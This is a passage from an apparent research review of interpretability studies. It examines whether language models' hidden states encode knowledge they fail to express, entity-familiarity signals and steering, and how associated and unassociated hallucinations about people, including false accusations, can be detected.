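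A model can "say" something by writing it as an answer or by confirming it when someone proposes it. The researchers tried three external scores: the probability that the model writes an answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The last, known as P(True), was the best of the three in every comparison. For Llama-3-8B in particular, the gap between the probe and P(True) was considerably smaller than the gap between the probe and the other two scores. That model will therefore confirm much of what it fails to write if someone proposes it, and a developer could get at that information by having the model check its own draft.

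In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and the model's probability of writing "BMW" was 0.76, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct answers first, so K was 1. The error presumably comes from a strong learned link between "B58" and BMW. According to the recall view, discussed later, this type of mistake is the hardest to detect.

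But even a perfect ranking doesn't determine what threshold a filter should use. The probe scored the correct answers 0.465 and 0.080, with "BMW Group" close behind at 0.065. A filter that blocked every answer scoring below 0.5 would have blocked all of them, including the correct ones.

In 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9 percent of all questions. The figure fell to 7.2 percent when they counted only cases where the model also assigned the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

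Those cases don't each show that the model had stored a fact it could not express. The added answers came from a database of real people and companies, while some of the sampled wrong answers may have been names that belong to nobody. A probe that gave familiar names higher scores would rank many of the added answers highly without any information about who married whom. The marriage questions could test this by including, as wrong answers, equally well-known people who married someone else.

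The practical gain was also modest. The models' single most probable answer was right 21.2 percent of the time on average. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent, and to 32.0 percent when the candidates included the right answers that the models had never produced. K can be high even when the top-ranked answer is wrong. If a question has one correct answer and 100 wrong ones, ranking the correct answer second gives a K of 0.99.

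Gekhman and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may arise in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage may concentrate probability on one answer and leave almost none for other plausible answers, including the correct one. It may also reward fluent style over accuracy. They did not test these hypotheses.

The definition works well for Ada Quillfeather. "Acquitted" is correct, "convicted" and "pleaded guilty" are plausible alternatives, and a researcher could compare a probe's ranking of them with the model's output. If the probe ranked "acquitted" first while the model wrote "convicted", that would be evidence of hidden knowledge. Whether the model was also being dishonest is a separate question, which belongs in the discussion of lies and mistakes.

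The definition doesn't apply to Tarrowby's case. It assumes a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a novelist, marriage and a husband. The question "What crime did a court convict Edwin Tarrowby of?" has no correct answer, so there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. Gekhman and colleagues discuss the alternative of scoring whole claims. Researchers could then check whether "has no criminal record" ranks above "has a conviction for fraud". But a model that learned nothing about him would have to base that ranking on how common criminal records are, or on how such sentences are usually worded.

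### Better ways of reading the output

Some evidence for hidden knowledge comes from outside question answering. In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a linear regression on models' hidden states to estimate figures such as a county's unemployment or a company's total assets. Its estimates were more accurate than the numbers the models wrote. But the regression had an advantage, because it learned from real statistics how hidden states correspond to figures, and the models received no such training.

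Any result of this kind depends on how well researchers question the model. Hidden knowledge is defined as knowledge beyond what any external score reveals, but an experiment can try only a few scores. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better probe might uncover more. But a better external score might also uncover more, which would shrink the gap between internal and external knowledge.

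That is roughly what happened to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*. An earlier version of their paper reported that hidden states were much better than output probabilities for picking the right answer on multiple-choice tests. Like Marks and Tegmark, they used a difference of means, but they compared the right answer with the wrong answers to the same question and averaged over 50 questions. For a new question, they chose the answer whose hidden state lay furthest along the resulting direction. On ARC-Challenge, a science test with mostly four options per question, this method was right 80 percent of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B and 59 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 48 and 46 percent when choosing by output probability.

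Subtracting the wrong answers was essential. For Gemma-2-2B, the direction computed this way picked the right answer 66.5 percent of the time. The researchers also tried a direction from the question with no answer to the question with the right one. This direction was far more consistent from question to question, but it picked the right answer only 27.6 percent of the time, close to guessing, because it captured what changes when any answer follows a question.

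The weak point was the output baseline. It scored each option separately, by the probability of its words as a continuation of the question (called cloze scoring), so the model never saw the options together. The current version of the paper, from October 2026, covers 12 models and adds baselines that list the options with letters, as in an exam, and read the model's choice from its output. Armstrong and colleagues now report that, on knowledge tests, the internal direction beats cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test but falls below the best lettered baseline in all 36. The models' outputs contained at least as much information as the direction had found, but cloze scoring had failed to bring it out.

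This doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues, who used different questions and a stronger baseline than cloze scoring. But P(True) assesses one answer at a time, and we shouldn't be confident in the 40 percent figure until someone tests whether the model can match the probe by choosing from a lettered list of the same candidates. Such a list would include the right answer, though, and in the most striking cases of hidden knowledge the model never produces that answer unaided. A user who asks about Ada Quillfeather also doesn't supply a list of possible verdicts.

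TruthfulQA was the exception to the new result. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, so a model that has learned what people usually write will tend to answer them wrongly. Widely repeated false allegations resemble such misconceptions, so this exception is the part of the study most relevant to accusations against well-known people. But the direction may not be tracking truth on TruthfulQA. In the earlier version, a direction trained on TruthfulQA's own questions beat cloze scoring by 38 to 52 percentage points, while one trained on science questions beat it by only 5 to 13 in the three models tested. The first direction might partly reflect cautious wording, if the right answers in TruthfulQA tend to be more guarded than the wrong ones.

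Armstrong and colleagues also used the science direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's most probable answer. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7 percent. The researchers attribute the poor result to the difference in format between short exam options and free-form replies. Orgad and colleagues had more success choosing among 30 answers with probes trained on the model's own replies.

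Other recent work measures how much hidden states add when a detector already uses the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. These small gains show that hidden states contain some extra information about errors, but they are far from clear evidence for the view that models know more than they say.

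*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found even less. Hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points compared with features of the prompt, such as its topic. For questions about obscure subjects, they made predictions 2.5 points worse. According to the study, a model has to represent whether it will refuse or answer, because its own computation produces that choice, but nothing forces it to represent whether the answer is correct, which depends on the world. When a chatbot writes about Tarrowby, its internal state must lead to the word "fraud", but it need not represent that Tarrowby has no conviction.

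### Predicting errors from another model's hidden states

*No answer needed* reports probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, based on its hidden state after the question and before the first word of the answer. The probes were trained on general trivia and tested on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. This could be read as evidence that the models know when they are likely to be wrong.

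Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested that reading by asking whether the prediction needs the model's own hidden states. They gave the same questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, one using its own hidden states and others using those of the other models. They also included an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search and doesn't answer questions.

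On three sets of factual questions, Llama's and Qwen's hidden states predicted each model's own errors no better than the best outside model's hidden states did. Gemma's hidden states predicted its own errors better than any outside model's, by about 0.02 AUROC. But they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors, so Gemma's advantage may come from richer representations of questions in general. On mathematics, no model had an advantage in predicting its own errors.

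Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was obscuring an advantage of using a model's own hidden states to predict its success. On the factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80 percent of the time, so a probe that predicted Gemma's success could also predict Llama's fairly well without access to Llama. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but there was still no advantage in mathematics.

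The advantage is often given as about 5 percent, which needs some explanation. It is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

share closed = (AUROC own − AUROC outside) / (1 − AUROC outside)

On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe beat the outside probe by 0.034 AUROC, closing 6.8 percent of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply that the outside probe scored about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the models' own probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 across the nine combinations. These are averages over layers, and the advantage is larger at the best layers, reaching 0.08 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Even so, the signal is faint on the questions where models disagree, which are the ones where private knowledge would matter most.

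Part of the advantage could also come from the test's design. When two models disagree, the peer is right exactly when the first model is wrong, so any information in the peer's hidden states about its own success is misleading about the first model's. This handicaps the outside probe, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same handicap applied in mathematics and gave no model an advantage there. The factual advantage also grew from the early layers to the deeper ones, which is consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory.

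These results make it hard to say that a model itself knows when it is wrong, because on most questions another system can make the same prediction from the same words. A librarian could guess that a chatbot will make mistakes about a retired land surveyor, but that guess would not be evidence of what the chatbot represents. The factual advantage is evidence that models have a small amount of private information about their own reliability.

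The private information is also about the question rather than any particular claim. Ashuach and colleagues read the hidden states before the model had written anything, so their probes would give the question about Tarrowby the same score whether the model then called him a fraudster or a surveyor. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers, which comes closer to testing for knowledge about the claim. A useful next step would be to rank the same 1,000 answers using a second model's hidden states. If this worked as well as using the first model's own, the ranking would reflect what language models generally learn about the subject, and "hidden knowledge" would be a misleading name for it.

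Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns, which removed what each question was asking. The probes kept a substantial part of their performance on the factual sets. This suggests that much of what they detect is how familiar the people and things in the question are.

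## The view that models recognise the person and do not judge the claim

If the names in a question are enough to predict many of a model's errors, some signals that appear to mark a claim as false may only mark a name as unfamiliar. On this view, a model that writes "Edwin Tarrowby committed fraud" may represent the name as unfamiliar without representing the claim as false.

### Features for known and unknown names

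The main evidence comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues applied to a truth probe. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from unlabelled hidden states, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to. It approximates a hidden state h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

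Each d is a direction, or feature, each a is the strength of that feature in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Writing ĥ for the approximation, training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. When only a few features are active at a time, each tends to respond to something people can describe.

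Ferrando and colleagues took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, finish sentences about them. For players, the missing details were birthplace, birth date and teams. The researchers labelled a player "known" to a model if it got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are rough, since a model can guess an attribute or have learned facts they did not test.

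They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name and scored every feature:

score = (share of known names where it is active) − (share of unknown names where it is active)

A feature active on 80 percent of known players and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.75. To find signals of unfamiliarity, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for any kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories. A feature with 0.75 for players and 0.20 for songs would count as 0.20.

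Scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Rare wording doesn't explain the pattern, because the features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was.

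The features are unreliable at detecting people the model does not know. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active for 53 percent in Gemma 2 2B, 55 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Many new songs have titles made of familiar words, which may explain some of the misses. The names of new people are also made of familiar parts, usually a common first name and a surname that appeared in the training data.

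### Steering towards refusal or invention

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the features affect what a chatbot writes. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states, starting at the end of the name:

h′ = h + α d

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer nearly 100 percent of the questions. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown that the model normally declined to answer. The researchers had found both features in the version of the model from before chat training, so chat training probably taught the model to refuse by using a signal it already had.

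The effect is uneven, as the outputs about the player Leo Barnhorst show. When asked where he was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin, although the researchers' test had classed him as unknown to it. At α = 200 the model declined to answer, and at α = 400 it said it could find no information about him. But at α = 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

The features also affect recall. In the account by Geva and colleagues, attention carries information from the name to the end of the sentence. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Recognition might therefore influence how much learned information about a person reaches the answer.

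The steering results were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, strengthening the "known" feature did not reduce refusals at all.

### Declining as the default

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The model declines to answer by default, because any question from a user activates features that favour a reply such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a record of this person". A familiar name activates other features that suppress the first group, and the model answers.

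The invented name Michael Batkin activates no such features, so the model declines when a user asks which sport he plays. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model replied that he plays chess. The model learned to decline when it was trained as an assistant. Without the chat format, it guessed even with no intervention, completing "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", because a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport.

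In the reverse experiment, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

They also traced a mistake the model made without intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, but the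 model had no correct title ready and produced a plausible one.

A model could make an unfounded accusation in the same way. A user might ask what crime a well-known senator committed when the model has learned a lot about the senator but nothing about any crime. The familiar name would suppress the refusal, and the model could then name an offence because the question asks for one. This is an inference from an example about a research paper, and models may have extra training against making such accusations.

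### Whether models use the signal

Steering shows that a signal can change behaviour when researchers make it very strong. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden states. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features at strengths that occur naturally. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745, and that strong steering raises refusals from 33 to 79 percent on 400 questions. But when they set the "unknown" feature to a value near the top of its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

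They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the signal between them. If the model relies on the signal, giving a known name the value from an unknown one should make the model refuse, and the opposite swap should stop it from refusing. The table gives each effect as a share of the natural difference in refusals between the two groups. The last two rows use a difference of means between known and unknown names instead of a single feature.

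| Signal | Refusals produced | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference of means, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Difference of means, Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 7% |

No single feature had an effect clearly different from zero. In Llama, the broader direction was almost enough to cause a refusal, but the model still refused most of the time without it, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. These results do not cast doubt on the existence of a recognition signal, but they weaken the claim that Ferrando and colleagues found the one the model uses.

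Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap. From layer 5 onward, a probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". But steering the model along a difference of means between the two groups made it invent more answers. Even before the first layer, the size of the name's input vector gave the right classification 83 percent of the time, so part of the signal is that invented names look odd. Tarrowby's surname looks odd too, but that part of the signal would be missing for a private citizen called John Miller.

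Steering had a stronger effect on a larger and newer model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction for familiarity while it answered questions about Polish athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Steering the other way lowered its refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies instead. Brzezinka steered the model at every token of the answer, so the experiment shows that the direction can strongly affect the model's answers, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

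The same study compared the largest model in each of four families. Qwen3-14B and two models trained on Polish text each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented people and places, and never refused. Probes of their hidden states could still distinguish real names from invented ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that refused. It did so in 52 to 64 percent of answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3 percent of those about real cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies. A chatbot could therefore represent Tarrowby's name as unfamiliar and still write that he committed fraud, because its training never connected that signal to a refusal.

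Whether a model refuses may also depend on the first few words of its answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became refusals. Forcing the same opening words, without changing the hidden states, worked equally well. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. The steering direction seems to affect whether the model starts to decline, not what it has learned.

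### What recognition can reveal about an accusation

Because attention covers only the text so far, the hidden state at the end of "Edwin Tarrowby" is the same whether the next words are "committed fraud" or "surveyed land". A signal read at that point can indicate that anything the model writes next about him is likely to be unsupported, but it applies to true sentences as well as false ones.

If the signal reflects only whether the model recognises the person, it gives no warning about a claim against a celebrity, whether the claim is true or false. A detector built on it could still score well on a test that mixes celebrities and strangers. Suppose a company collects 100 accusations against strangers, of which 95 are false, and 100 against celebrities, of which 40 are false. A detector that flags every stranger and no celebrity would catch 95 of the 135 false accusations and wrongly flag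 only 5 true ones. Its AUROC would be 0.81 overall but 0.5 within each group, which is no better than chance. This failure would show up only if the detector were scored separately on accusations against equally familiar people.

However, recognition cannot explain all the earlier results. Marks and Tegmark's datasets paired true and false statements about the same city, and Gekhman and colleagues ranked right and wrong answers to the same question. A signal that depended only on the name would have scored 0.5 on both. The strict view, that models recognise names and represent nothing about claims, is therefore wrong for ordinary facts they have learned. Recognition could still explain the results of detectors that researchers have tested only on mixtures of famous and obscure people.

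Ferrando and colleagues also looked for something closer to doubt about an answer. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. But they measured the feature before the answer began, so it couldn't depend on which answer the model gave. They also left out the basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them, so the result covers only films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about undisclosed facts, including a report of a shooting "for reasons unknown". An accurate crime report might therefore activate the feature through wording alone.

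### Partly known people

Many of the people most exposed to false accusations are only somewhat known, such as a local councillor or a surgeon who may appear on a few dozen web pages. Ferrando and colleagues discarded cases in this middle range, because a player for whom the model got only one of three attributes right was neither known nor unknown.

Brzezinka's main dataset covers this middle range. It contains 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten groups by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, plus 240 invented names. In Bielik-11B, a model trained mainly for Polish, the familiarity score rose with page views (a correlation of 0.57). The share of correct answers also rose, from 6 percent in the least viewed group to 68 percent in the most viewed. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the correlation between familiarity score and page views was only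 about 0.1. Their hidden states separated real names from invented ones but varied little with fame, so an obscure Polish writer could have nearly the same familiarity score as a national celebrity.

Training data seems to cause much of this difference. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation in one 12-billion-parameter model from 0.10 to 0.28. Brzezinka points out that a model can register that someone exists without having any usable facts about them. According to Anthropic, Claude's default refusal can fail in this same situation. A councillor whose name is just familiar enough to register could be at greater risk than Tarrowby, at least with models that decline questions about strangers.

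The largest open model in these recognition experiments has 14 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can also test recognition using only models' answers, which lets them include larger models. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things. They counted a model as recognising someone only if it gave a specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. On average, 40 percent of the models recognised a given working researcher, and 12 percent recognised a given gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because one model can recognise a person whom another doesn't, a test for unsupported accusations has to establish familiarity separately for each model.

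Asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it knows a person. Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better. The answers correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the whole group of models knew each name, but hardly at all with what the answering model had shown it knew. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity that was unknown to it, the model also tended towards "Yes".

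### Shared names

Suppose a court convicted a very famous cricketer called Colin Wraxby of fixing matches, and a schoolteacher with the same name has no criminal record. If a user asks about the teacher, the name will trigger the model's normal recognition signal because of the cricketer, and the model may answer with the cricketer's conviction.

Extra details can help the model distinguish people who share a name, but they can affect the hidden state at the name only if they come before it, as "schoolteacher" does in "the schoolteacher Colin Wraxby". In "Colin Wraxby, who teaches at a school in Leeds", the detail comes after the name, so the hidden state there is the same as it would be for the cricketer, and any correction has to happen at later tokens. Li and Shi added a clause about each person's role and field after the name, and gave no credit for a fluent biography of someone else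 with that name.

Che and Li studied the opposite case, in which one thing has two names. They asked 500 questions twice, once with a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" for the video game, and once with a rare one, such as "BFP4F". The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also made the "known" feature more active. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all the accuracy gain, while copying only that feature recovered none. The feature thus responds to how familiar a name is, but what the model can retrieve depends on the rest of the hidden state.

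That finding suggests a test with pairs of people who share a name but only one of whom has a conviction. The sentence "Colin Wraxby fixed cricket matches" is true of one man and false of the other, so a probe could classify it correctly only if the hidden states also represented which man the conversation was about.

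## The view that internal states register recall, not truth

Barack Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago" in the text that language models learn from. Cheang and colleagues point out that a model can use this link to write either "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which they count as true, or "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", which is false because he was born in Honolulu. The first sentence is also false. Obama went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and later taught law in Chicago, so "Obama taught law in Chicago" would work as the true example.

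In both cases, the model draws on something it learned about Obama, so Cheang and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference) expected the hidden states to look much the same. If hidden states mainly register recall, a probe that seems to detect falsehood may only be detecting that the model recalled nothing.

An associated hallucination is a false answer that depends on a strong learned link to the person. An unassociated hallucination depends little on anything the model learned about the person, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, who is unfamiliar to the model.

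### Sorting errors by blocking the name

The researchers gave two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, 12,293 unfinished sentences about people in Wikidata. Each was missing the name of the person's father, mother or spouse, or the person's date of birth, as in "The name of the father of [subject] is". These details have one checkable answer and are hard to guess.

To sort the wrong answers, they processed each sentence again while blocking attention to the name, a technique they took from Geva and colleagues. Attention gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so no information flows from it. The researchers then compared the model's probabilities for the next token without the block (P) and with it (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

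M = ½ (P + Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)]

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far P or Q is from their average, M. The result is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing. It can't exceed log 2, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms, even if P and Q have no tokens in common. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) describes this upper bound as one of the measure's attractions.

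Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 as Obama's birthplace, and blocking his name reduces this to 0.2. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, M is 0.5 for each outcome. Both KL terms are then 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, so the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name reduces the probability of "Portland" only from 0.4 to 0.3, the divergence is about 0.008.

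Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16 percent of its errors were associated. The share for Mistral was 14 percent.

This threshold is demanding because even some correct answers fall below their own average. An error can depend on the name as much as many correct answers do and still count as unassociated, so the 16 percent figure probably understates how many errors involve some learned link.

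### Detecting the two kinds of error

In LLaMA-3-8B, the hidden states at the person's name were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, they were about 5 percent smaller in layers 10 to 15, and attention carried less information from the name to the last token of the sentence.

The hidden states at that last token also differed. The researchers compared the states within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. In early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 in every group. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. Information about different people makes the hidden states less similar. Without it, they still mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, which is the same for everyone.

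Unassociated hallucinations therefore form a cluster that a probe can learn to detect, while associated hallucinations are scattered among the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The table shows the average AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B when the wrong answers were all of one kind.

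| What the detector used | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

An AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing, so the hidden states contain some information that separates associated hallucinations from facts, but it is a poor basis for a filter. At a cutoff of 0.5, the last-token detector caught 60 percent of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32 percent of correct answers. The detector for unassociated hallucinations caught 87 percent and wrongly flagged 7.5 percent. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed showed a similar gap, with AUROCs of 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated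 ones.

The researchers also trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. But it refused only 28 percent of those that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5 percent it refused among questions it had answered correctly. The training therefore gave no protection against associated hallucinations beyond making the model more reluctant to answer in general. When the researchers instead trained the model to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations, it refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

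### How fame changes the type of error

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the least and most viewed groups. The last row follows from the others.

| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |
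| Associated share of all errors | 1 / 95 ≈ 1% | 14 / 48 ≈ 29% |

The model made about half as many errors about the most viewed people, but far more of them were hard to detect.

Which errors a filter would miss depends heavily on how widely viewed the person is. A detector that caught 87 percent of unassociated hallucinations and 60 percent of associated ones, whoever the person was, would miss about 45 unassociated and 56 associated hallucinations in 1,000 answers about the most viewed people. In 1,000 answers about the least viewed people, it would miss about 125 unassociated and 4 associated ones. Just over half of the missed errors about the most viewed people would therefore rest on a real association. A single detector would probably do worse, because these rates come from two detectors trained separately. When Cheang and colleagues mixed both kinds of error in training, the AUROC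 for unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Larger models may not follow the same pattern. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it. Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the obscure ones. Letting the model reason before it answered raised recall by about 20 percentage points for obscure pages and 11 for popular ones.

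A large model may thus have learned the right answer about many people LLaMA-3-8B would not have learned about, and still answer incorrectly. Calderon and colleagues examined only outputs, so we don't know whether the hidden states behind such an error would look like recall. Even the obscure pages they used came from Wikipedia, and a private citizen like Edwin Tarrowby doesn't have a page there.

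### Two accusations

These results come from questions about parents, spouses and birth dates, so applying them to accusations is an inference. Suppose a model falsely writes that a court convicted Tarrowby of fraud. Blocking his name would probably change the probability of "fraud" very little, since the model has learned nothing about him and the question may suggest a crime. The claim would be an unassociated hallucination, which a probe has a good chance of detecting. But the probe would be detecting the absence of recall, so it would probably also flag a correct guess that he was a surveyor.

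The invented mayor Ada Quillfeather, whom a court acquitted of bribery, is a harder case because coverage of her trial often puts her name near "bribery" and "court". A model could use the same link between her name and the crime to produce both the true claim that she stood trial for bribery and the false claim that a court convicted her of it, as with Obama and Chicago. Even reports of her acquittal would strengthen that link. If the model wrote that the court convicted her, its hidden states might look like those behind an accurate sentence about the trial. Training it to decline questions about people it doesn't know would be unlikely to help.

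Being famous isn't enough to put someone in Quillfeather's position. A third of LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the most viewed people were unassociated hallucinations, so a model can recognise a name and still make little use of it. A probe for recall might therefore catch an invented crime attributed to a famous senator with no known crimes, while a probe for recognition would miss it. The people most at risk of undetectable false accusations would then be those the training text already connects with the crime, including acquitted defendants, witnesses and victims.

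### How much the sorting determines the result

Cheang and colleagues selected associated hallucinations because they depended on the name, so it is unsurprising that attention from the name affects them. The researchers acknowledge this and offer separate checks. When they corrupted the hidden states at the name, or at the last token, the model's output changed a lot for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and less for unassociated hallucinations.

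The check at the name is only partly independent, because corrupting the hidden state there damages the same information that the block cuts off. The size of the hidden states in early layers is better evidence, since measuring it requires no intervention. The relationship with page views is also better evidence, because the researchers did not use page views in the sorting.

The probes could in principle have detected associated hallucinations well, because a model could depend heavily on a name and still carry, in the same hidden state, a signal that its answer was wrong. With 2,000 examples, the probes found only a faint signal of this kind. The AUROC of 0.69 may overstate even that, because every associated hallucination has a higher divergence than the average correct answer. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy by detecting unusually strong reliance on the name.

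The easy detection of unassociated hallucinations is due more to the sorting, which picked out errors with low reliance and compared them with correct answers of all kinds. A fairer test would compare unassociated hallucinations with correct answers below the reliance threshold, and associated hallucinations with correct answers above it. If unassociated hallucinations then became much harder to detect, that would support the claim that probes detect recall, but if detection stayed high, the hidden states would have to contain something more than recall.

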